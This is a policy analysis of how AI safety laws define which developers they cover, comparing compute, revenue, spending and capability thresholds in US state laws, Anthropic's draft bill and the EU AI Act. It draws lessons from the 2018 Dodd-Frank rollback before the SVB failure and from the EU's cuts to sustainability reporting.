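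Some state laws contain clauses that tie them to federal rules. California's yearly recommendations must follow a federal definition where possible. California and New York also have reciprocity clauses, which let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by complying with federal ones that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. This saves work for a company that both governments cover. But suppose Congress set up federal reporting for models above 10^26 operations and New York then lowered its own threshold to 10^25. The newly covered developers would have no federal report to send, so they would need a separate system for New York and could fairly complain. The more states rely on a federal system, the harder it becomes for them to cover developers that Congress left out.

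Congress could make the threshold even harder to change. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require government testing of models above 10^26 operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission's change to the compute threshold stands unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

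Copying between states can hold a threshold in place only up to a point, because a single state could widen coverage for almost the whole country. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three laws each reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. If California alone lowered its revenue threshold to $100 million, a newly covered company in Texas would have to comply or keep its models out of California. The numbers are therefore stuck for as long as California leaves them alone, but if California changed them, other states could copy the new numbers as quickly as they copied the old ones. New York's legislators introduced their amendments in January 2026, and the governor signed them in March.

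### Who should come next

Start-up investors and trade groups have opposed these laws even when the laws exempt start-ups. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and others argued that SB 1047's liability rules would stifle "Little Tech". SB 53 had no such rules, and its opponents instead raised concerns about paperwork, trade secrets and inconsistent state laws, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. The opponents may have exaggerated, but a start-up that expects to grow has reason to care about the duties it would face at $500 million. Some of the trade groups also have large technology companies as members, so their opposition does not come only from exempt firms.

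David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, has been the most prominent critic. That year he accused the AI company Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation for its own benefit, and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, including Anthropic itself.

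The argument became more specific in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected in particular to its compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

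The case for wider coverage is that smaller models may become dangerous too, as both Newsom's veto message and the California committee warned. Yet few people are pressing to cover smaller companies now. Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft mostly for other reasons. They said it would override some state laws and, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, make a dangerous model harder to stop.

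They also objected to another threshold the draft had copied, which let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face intrusion fell far below this threshold. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the company had taken the figures from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. California had chosen them to decide which risks developers must plan for and report, which is a much milder use than deciding when a court may stop a model.

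### Would Anthropic's bill reach start-ups?

Anthropic told Reuters that the draft put its June proposals into legal form, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Those proposals, set out in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), apply only to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, and only if the developer either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds in its summary of the draft.

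Sacks would have a good case if compute were the only consideration. At the prices in the earlier example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. After five more years of improvement at 49% a year, they would cost about $1.9 million, which plenty of start-ups could afford.

The revenue threshold keeps nearly all of those start-ups out. A company with $20 million in AI revenue would need almost three years of tripling to reach $500 million. Few companies grow that fast, and one that did would by then be hard to describe as a small start-up. Because the threshold rises with inflation, inflation alone would not push companies over it the way it pushed ordinary shops over the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash.

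Four invented companies show how Anthropic's tests compare with the main duties in the state laws:

| Company | Main duties in the state laws | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 2 × 10^25 operations, $30 million in AI revenue, $100 million in AI research | No | No |
| Growing AI company: 3 × 10^25 operations, $600 million in AI revenue | No | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory: 3 × 10^26 operations, $20 million in revenue, $2 billion in AI research | No, only the lighter duties | Yes |
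| Industrial group: 2 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion in revenue but $200 million from AI, $600 million in AI research | Yes | No |

Anthropic's scope is wider than the states' for companies whose main business is AI, and it includes rich laboratories without sales, which the states' scope misses. It is narrower for large companies that do some AI work on the side, because it counts only revenue from AI.

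Sacks's prediction comes closest to being right for established software companies. If a firm adds an AI assistant to all its products, a regulator might count most of its sales as AI revenue. And if adapting another company's model counts as developing one, the firm could pass the compute test without a large training run of its own. Cooley already advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether New York's law applies to them. Under these readings, the bill could eventually cover many of Silicon Valley's largest companies, which can afford auditors, but that is still far short of "most of Silicon Valley". Clear definitions of "AI revenue" and "developer" would remove most of the doubt about which companies are covered.

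Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million and welcomed advice from start-ups on the figure. After California enacted a threshold of $500 million, Anthropic's next proposal used the same number. The company may have changed its mind on the merits, but a figure that legislators have already accepted is also easier to defend.

The framework would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, but the leaked draft seems to leave the agency little room to act on its review. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the agency's rulemaking power "almost nonexistent". Start-ups should find that reassuring, since no official could easily lower the thresholds to reach them. But anyone who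 wants to cover smaller developers later would have to go back to Congress.

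## When coverage is cut back

A legislature can narrow a law by raising the threshold, which frees some companies from duties they already have. It can also cancel or postpone a scheduled step before the law covers the next group of companies. A higher level of government can override the law, as Congress can with most state laws.

Postponement often leads to a lasting exemption, though it seems the mildest of these cutbacks because the duty stays in the law. The SEC postponed the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement for small companies six times before Congress exempted them permanently, and the EU has repeatedly renewed its 2012 suspension of the emissions permit requirement for long-haul flights.

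### Dodd-Frank and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. The Act directed the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses), cash reserves, plans for winding up a failed bank, and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession.

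Regional banks complained that the $50 billion threshold treated them like Wall Street giants. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), served technology start-ups and had about $40 billion in assets in 2015, when its chief executive asked Congress to raise the threshold. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, also came to think the threshold was too low.

In May 2018 Congress raised the main threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, with votes from both parties. It let the Federal Reserve apply the stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve did so in a much lighter form. The $50 billion threshold had stood for almost eight years, but most of the detailed standards had applied only since January 2015, so the smallest covered banks were subject to them for less than three and a half years.

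SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it was selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave the day after that, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

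The Federal Reserve also worked out which rules SVB would have faced if Congress and the central bank had left the old system alone:

| Requirement | SVB's rules in March 2023 | SVB's rules under the old system |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | Every two years, starting in 2024 | Every year, starting in 2020 |
| Stress test by the bank itself | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
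| Standard liquidity ratio | None yet | The full ratio, which SVB would have failed |
| Losses on bonds the bank might sell | Could leave them out of its capital | Had to deduct them |
| Plan for winding up the parent company | None | Required |

The liquidity ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash it would lose in a 30-day crisis. A bank subject to the full ratio needs at least 100%. SVB would have had about 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023, when it would have been about $14 billion short. Deducting its bond losses would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%.

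These gaps look small compared with the run. An extra $14 billion would have covered a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. A capital ratio of 10.4% was still well above the required 7%, and neither set of rules counted the roughly $15 billion SVB had lost on bonds it planned to hold to maturity. The Federal Reserve concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. They might also have led the bank or its supervisors to act earlier.

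The liquidity result also depends on SVB's foreign exposure, which has little to do with the $50 billion threshold. Under the old system, the full ratio applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, and SVB qualified through its foreign exposure in 2020. Without its foreign business, SVB would have faced only a reduced ratio, which the Federal Reserve estimated it would have met. The Federal Reserve also acknowledged that SVB might have kept its foreign exposure below $10 billion to avoid the stricter rules.

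The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) gives further reasons for doubt. The worst case in the Federal Reserve's 2022 stress test assumed interest rates would fall, so it would not have tested the effect of the rising rates that hurt SVB. The liquidity ratio also treats government bonds as the safest kind of asset, even after their price has dropped. Some people therefore argued that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, should have caught the problem.

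American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* objected that the Federal Reserve had blamed the 2018 reform, rather than inflation and its own interest-rate rises, for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented preliminary findings from a new review by the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group. The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022 but did not act promptly, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The consultants blamed the delay on a culture of risk aversion and confusion about who could make decisions, and found that the 2018 changes had not caused it.

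The Federal Reserve has not released Starling's full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the report appeared to "rewrite history". She had earlier called for an investigation into the hiring of Starling because of the firm's connections to Randal Quarles, who ran bank supervision when the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules. In February, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had warned Bowman that the review might be an effort to shift blame.

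The two reviews disagree about why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review found that supervisors had hesitated to apply large-bank standards early because policymakers wanted lighter supervision. But in presenting the new findings, Bowman did not dispute that SVB had fewer requirements after the cut. The most defensible reading is that the cut left SVB weaker and less closely watched, but that bad management and slow supervisors might have caused it to fail under the old rules too.

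SVB also outgrew the lighter rules, passing $100 billion in assets in 2021. But because of the transition period, its first stress test by the Federal Reserve would have come in 2024, a year after it failed. An AI developer could grow much more during a similar grace period. If its training runs grew fivefold each year, they would be 125 times larger after three years.

Supporters of the 2018 law had argued that banks with less than $250 billion in assets were unlikely to endanger the financial system. When SVB and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, the government feared a general run and guaranteed all their deposits. Congress still did not restore the old threshold, and a Federal Reserve notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the threshold as $250 billion in March 2026. That month regulators proposed making banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets count most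 unrealised gains and losses in their capital, phased in over five years (Orrick, 2026). So even the failure of a bank that legislators had released from stricter rules led only to a proposal, three years later, to restore some of them.

### Sustainability reporting in the EU

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, was designed to start with large companies and then extend to smaller ones. It requires companies to report on how they affect the environment and society, and on how problems such as climate change could affect them. An older, weaker law covered about 11,700 companies, and the European Commission expected the new one to cover about 50,000 once it applied to every group.

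| First financial year in the 2022 law | Companies | What the EU did later |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | They started on time, but many will leave the scope after 2026 |
| 2025 | Other large companies, meaning those that met two of three tests: €25 million in assets, €50 million in turnover, 250 employees | Postponed to 2027, then mostly cancelled |
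| 2026 | Smaller listed companies | Postponed to 2028, then cancelled |
| 2028 | Non-EU groups with more than €150 million in EU sales | Raised the threshold to €450 million |

The Commission proposed both the postponement and the cuts on 26 February 2025. Legislators agreed to the postponement in under two months, through a directive nicknamed "stop-the-clock". They took a year to agree to the cuts, which the Parliament approved on 16 December 2025 and the Council on 24 February 2026, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*.

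Under the final text, an EU company has to report only if it has both more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). A company with €2 billion in turnover and 900 employees is therefore out of scope, although it would easily have met the old tests. The directive entered into force on 18 March 2026, and governments have until 19 March 2027 to put the reporting changes into national law.

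The legislature cut more than the Commission had asked for. The Commission's proposal would have removed about 80% of the companies, according to ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting*. KnowESG's *EU Omnibus Package cuts CSRD and CSDDD obligations* puts the final figure at around 90%. If 50,000 was a good estimate of the full scope, about 5,000 companies remain, less than half the number that had to report before the EU tried to widen the law. Some of the companies leaving have already been reporting. According to Janknecht's *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, the first group stays in scope for financial years that begin before the end of 2026, after which its members with 501 to 1,000 employees can stop.

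The EU's chemicals deadlines may have held because they were written into the law. This protects later steps only while their opponents lack the majority to amend the law. The EU's sustainability deadlines were also written into law, and the EU changed them by amending it.

The final chemicals deadline fell mainly on large companies, many of which probably had experience of registering. The later sustainability groups, by contrast, would have added about 38,000 companies that had never filed such a report, more than three times the number already reporting. Suppliers outside the law also had a grievance, because large customers asked them for data to put in their own reports. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* lists limiting this effect on small businesses as one of the directive's aims.

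Politics had also changed, as the June 2024 elections moved the Parliament to the right and the Commission made European competitiveness a priority. The final directive does include a review clause that allows the scope to be extended later, according to Grant Thornton's *EU Council signs off on agreement to simplify sustainability reporting* (2026). The EU's chemicals law has a similar arrangement for polymers, which companies still don't have to register.

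### The EU delays and narrows its high-risk AI rules

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a sensitive use, such as sorting job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The rules for high-risk systems cover far more companies than the rules for systemic-risk models. The first high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier.

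The new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of a year. The official reason, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that the national authorities, the testing arrangements and the technical standards that would help companies comply were all late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

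The delay will exempt some systems indefinitely. Under the amended Article 111 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. An employer's screening tool that goes on sale in June 2027 would have been covered under the old timetable, but will now be exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

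The Digital Omnibus also narrowed the rules directly. An AI system used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products that the Act's high-risk requirements don't cover directly, so those requirements can apply to machines only through the EU's separate machinery law. A product also no longer counts as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment solely because of an issue such as radio interference.

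By 2 August 2027, the Commission must further narrow the AI Act by identifying high-risk products whose own safety laws already give equal protection and limiting the Act's requirements for them. The Act now has a firmer timetable for reducing these requirements than for updating the compute threshold for systemic-risk models.

The amendment also added bans, for companies of any size, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It left the scope of the systemic-risk rules unchanged. Those rules cover few companies and had applied to new models since August 2025, while the high-risk rules cover many companies and hadn't yet taken effect. This suggests that narrow rules already in effect are less likely to be cut, although the high-risk rules also had a particular problem, the lack of standards.

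### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses that used such systems to make important decisions about people would also have needed a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026.

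They couldn't agree on how, so in a special session in August 2025 they moved the start to 30 June 2026 to gain time. In May 2026, they replaced the law with Senate Bill 189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Businesses will instead have to tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, explain unfavourable decisions to them, and let them correct wrong data and ask for human review.

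Colorado mainly cut duties. It still regulates automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, and puts obligations on both developers and the businesses that use their systems. A count of states with AI laws would be the same, even though the most demanding parts of Colorado's law never took effect.

### Override from above

Congress can undo the coverage of several state laws at once. How much it removes depends on whether the federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor still lets states add duties or cover more companies, while a ceiling prevents both, even for companies the federal law leaves out.

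The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have capped what states could require on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's law, for example, requires a yearly independent audit from 2028 for a developer with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending that trains models above 10^26 operations. Under the July bill, that developer would have had to publish information about its safety practices, but only the top tier of developers, which excluded it, would have needed outside verification. The bill would have removed the Illinois audit requirement for this developer without a vote by any state legislator. States also could not have lowered their own thresholds to cover smaller developers.

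The three bills before Congress in December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place. Earlier, in May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so to cut back existing coverage the administration would have to win those lawsuits or persuade Congress to act.

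Food labelling shows how quickly a federal law can override a state one. On 1 July 2016 Vermont became the first state to require labels on genetically engineered food. On 29 July President Obama signed a federal law that overrode the requirement. The federal labelling rules, which exempted very small manufacturers and restaurants, became mandatory only in January 2022, so food companies had no duty to label these foods for more than five years. An AI law that overrode state laws immediately but gave a new regulator years to write its rules would leave a similar gap.

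### How often laws are cut back

Political scientists' estimates of how long agencies, spending programmes and laws survive depend heavily on what they count. Herbert Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) still existed in 1973. David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that this method misses agencies that were both created and terminated between those dates. He tracked agencies created from 1946 to 1997 and found that 62% had ended by 1997.

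In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003 and estimated how a surviving programme's chance of ending in a given year changed with its age and with politics. Congress regularly ended, shrank and reorganised programmes. Programmes were at greater risk when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them, and this turnover was the main predictor.

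A widening of coverage that lasts five years may still not last a generation, because even a modest yearly risk accumulates. For example, if a law had a 5% chance of losing coverage each year, its chance of avoiding any loss for n years would be 0.95^n, which is 77% over five years but only 36% over twenty.

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, measured how long major federal statutes lasted before Congress significantly amended them. They found that laws passed under divided government, when one party held the presidency and the other held at least one chamber of Congress, were more likely to be amended later. A plausible reason is that such laws contain compromises that neither side likes.

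Neither of the last two studies measures cuts in scope. A count of programme deaths would miss the 2018 cut to stricter bank supervision and the 2026 cut to EU sustainability reporting because both programmes survived, even though the EU programme lost around 90% of the companies it would have covered. A count of amendments would not distinguish the 2018 law that released banks from the 1972 law that extended job discrimination rules to smaller employers. To measure rollback, researchers would have to record how many companies each law covered every year.

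Coverage under a safety law is also probably easier to cut than these survival rates suggest, because spending programmes have beneficiaries who will defend them.

The finding about turnover fits the cases better. Democrats passed Dodd-Frank with very few Republican votes, and a Republican Congress raised its threshold after a change of president. The EU cut back its sustainability law after an election changed the Parliament. By this measure, the state AI laws look fairly safe from cuts by their own legislatures, because Democrats have large majorities in those of California, New York and Illinois. A change in Washington is a greater risk to their coverage, because a single federal law could override all three.

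## Drafting a threshold that can move

A legislature that wants coverage to change over time has to decide what the threshold measures and what makes it move. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed six main designs for AI thresholds.

| Design | What brings a developer into scope | Who has to act for coverage to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with periodic review | Training compute above a set figure | The official or legislature that receives the review |
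| Indexed number | Training compute above a figure that changes each year by a formula | Nobody, unless the formula proves wrong |
| Relative threshold | Training compute within a set factor of the largest run so far | The leading developer, by training a larger model |
| Company test | Yearly spending on AI research above a set amount | The company, by spending more or less |
| Capability test | A model that shows a dangerous ability in tests | Whoever runs the tests or revises them |
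| Compute filter, then evaluation | Training compute triggers testing, and the results decide the heavier duties | The evaluator, one model at a time |

Even with a fixed number, coverage also drifts as developers train larger models.

### Reviews and formulas

California sets its threshold as a fixed number and reviews it every year, but this design fails if nobody acts on the review's advice. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Their *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments written for the Institute for Law & AI on a report that Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends that the law name a competent official, provide enough staff and data, and set the review dates and the evidence the official must consider.

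*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, another article from the institute, cites a survey in which US federal agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to meet. It also suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take comments afterwards. This would save months, but it would speed up cuts in coverage as well as expansions.

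The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which advised Governor Newsom, recommends a way to replace what a threshold measures as well as its number. If training compute stopped being a good indicator of danger, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would do little good.

An indexed threshold changes by a formula in the statute. US merger law has indexed its thresholds to the size of the economy since 2005. For AI, the natural index is training efficiency. If the compute needed to produce a given ability falls to a third each year, the threshold falls to a third as well. The threshold would then be set in "effective compute", the amount a model would have needed with the methods of some base year.

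Government statisticians publish the size of the economy, but estimates of efficiency gains range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Suppose an ability takes 5 × 10^26 operations today, and the law divides a threshold of 10^26 by three each year. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the ability will be available below the threshold after about 16 months (ln(5) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3) = 1.3 years).

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because researchers have not agreed which measure of performance to base it on. They also think a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. If society gets better at defending itself against an AI capability, the threshold can fall more slowly, or even rise.

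### Thresholds that follow the leader

In Kumar and Manning's forecasts, a relative threshold keeps the number of models in scope roughly steady. But the regulator needs a reliable figure for the largest training run, and whether any other company is in scope depends on a competitor's decision. If the leaders stopped training larger models, the threshold would stop rising and smaller developers would gradually come into scope.

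*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose benchmark performance is no more than a year behind the best. When progress is slow, a year's progress is a small gap in performance, so very few systems would qualify. The paper acknowledges this problem and says that any legal threshold for audits must be changeable.

Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops that two Washington think tanks held on the subject, prefer a definition that moves with the most advanced models. They want regulation mainly to help the government understand what new models can do, and older models matter less for that purpose.

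Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities, and that the government raise the threshold only if the tests find none. This is more cautious than a formula tied to the largest training run, which would raise the threshold whatever the tests found.

### Testing the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies rather than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect leading companies' spending to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would need to revise a spending threshold less often.

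A test applied to companies also suits risks that don't come from any single model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a research secret, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system.

A spending threshold also avoids some of the accounting problems of a compute threshold. A compute threshold requires rules on whether to count failed training runs, the computation used to generate training data, and learning that continues after release. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. A spending threshold still requires rules on which salaries and computers count as AI research spending. Companies could also divide their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one.

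The main weakness of a company test is that a company can produce a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the test may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. Their design therefore suits a law that will continue to cover only the largest developers better than one that supporters hope to widen.

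### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures dangerous abilities directly, so a dangerous model stays in scope however little compute it took to train. But developers cannot know the result until they have trained the model, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought them under the law.

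*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the danger levels in AI companies' own safety policies into common numbers. These numbers would set when a company must strengthen its safeguards, not which companies a law covers, but a law that defined its scope by capability would need similar measurements.

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they estimate harm by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. They compare the total with and without AI. For cyberattacks, they could draw on damage estimates and tests in simulated networks, though many of their inputs are illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a number.

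In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on biology protocols by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 raised them by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small, so the differences could be noise. If a law had set its threshold at a factor of 2, whether it covered Opus 4.5 could have depended on chance.

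Anterola and colleagues proposed a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met when progress is at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 on an index that combines many benchmarks, 16 points more than a model the company had released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 between early 2024 and early 2025, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

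The earlier trend stays fixed because if it rose with progress, a steady acceleration might never cross the threshold. A relative compute threshold has a similar weakness, since it rises as the models it is supposed to cover grow.

### Using compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would combine compute with capability tests. Training compute would only pick out models for closer examination. Their developers would notify the regulator, test the models and take some precautions, and the test results would determine which safeguards were necessary. Compute is easy to calculate in advance but too crude to determine the final safeguards. It predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its abilities, which predict harm, but each prediction is imprecise.

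This design fails if the filter is set too high, because nobody has to test the models below it, but if it is set too low, evaluators can't keep up. According to the institute's article, improvements made after training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30. That is a reason to set the filter well below the level where danger is expected.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to check whether a model meets the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI policy that let companies decide whether it covered them, which led many not to comply.

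### Where the advice conflicts

These works largely agree that thresholds need updating and that compute should not be the only criterion. They disagree about tests based on the company rather than the model. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures of company size could miss a small developer with an influential model, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Arnold and Bernardo also prefer compute, combined with other measures. A test based on AI spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, avoids covering those large firms but could still miss a small developer.

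Researchers also disagree about which training compute to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training took 10 to 20% of the total, with many observers expecting more. These higher estimates weaken the case for excluding later training.

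They also disagree about capability tests. Arnold and Bernardo would pair the tests with compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues find them promising but ask which ones are trustworthy enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unwise to make a law's coverage depend on questions researchers have not settled. The failure to find a usable number for biological weapons supports their caution, but is a weaker reason not to use tests to adjust the duties of companies the law already covers.

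There is no agreement on whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Transformer's article favours a slow rise, which would spare start-ups. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both directions, and point out that a regulator who raises the threshold because computing has become cheaper accepts more risk in return for less paperwork. Cheaper chips let more companies train a given model without making it safer.

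### Six invented developers

An example with invented companies and figures shows how much the choice of design matters. Each entry gives the values for years 1, 2 and 3 in order, or a single value if it stays the same.

| Developer | Largest run, in units of 10^26 operations | Revenue, $ million | AI research spending, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, the leader | 5; 25; 125 | 10,000; 20,000; 40,000 | 8,000; 16,000; 32,000 |
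| Birch, an industrial group | 2 | 20,000 | 600 |
| Cedar, a well-funded laboratory | 3; 12; 48 | 0; 20; 60 | 2,000; 3,000; 5,000 |
| Dogwood, a start-up | 0.08; 0.4; 2 | 20; 60; 180 | 100; 200; 500 |
| Elm, a software company | 0.9 | 800 | 500 |
| Fir, a research company | 0.9 | 600 | 1,500 |

Alder's training runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models. The example assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year for every developer, and that a model becomes dangerous when it is as capable as one that 5 × 10^26 operations could produce in year 1. Reaching that level takes about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in year 2 and about 5.6 × 10^25 in year 3.

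The fixed threshold is 10^26 operations. The relative threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far, so it rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 and then 1.25 × 10^27. The company test covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with a dangerous model | Alder | Alder, Birch, Cedar | All six |
| In scope: fixed threshold | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood |
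| In scope: fixed threshold plus revenue above $500 million | Alder, Birch | Alder, Birch | Alder, Birch |
| In scope: relative threshold | All except Dogwood | Alder, Cedar | Alder, Cedar |
| In scope: company test | Alder, Cedar, Fir | Alder, Cedar, Fir | Alder, Cedar, Fir |

Elm and Fir train equally capable models throughout, but the company test covers only Fir, because Fir spends more on research. The relative threshold covers both companies in year 1, when their models are harmless, but no longer covers either by year 3, when their models become dangerous. No test in the table covers Elm's dangerous model in year 3.

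Birch and Dogwood have equally capable models in year 3. The fixed threshold covers both, but adding the revenue test, as the American state laws do, leaves only Birch with the main duties.

If each developer is counted once a year, there are ten cases of a developer with a dangerous model. The fixed threshold covers eight of them, the company test six, and the relative threshold five. Adding the revenue test to the fixed threshold reduces the number it covers from eight to five.

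The fixed threshold does well partly because the example is short. By year 5, the dangerous level would fall to about 6 × 10^24 operations, and the fixed threshold would miss every dangerous model between that level and 10^26. An indexed threshold that started at 10^26 and fell threefold each year would cover all ten cases, but only because the example assumes that legislators know the rate of improvement. If the danger came only from being near the frontier, the relative threshold would look much better, since it keeps the two developers with the largest models in scope.

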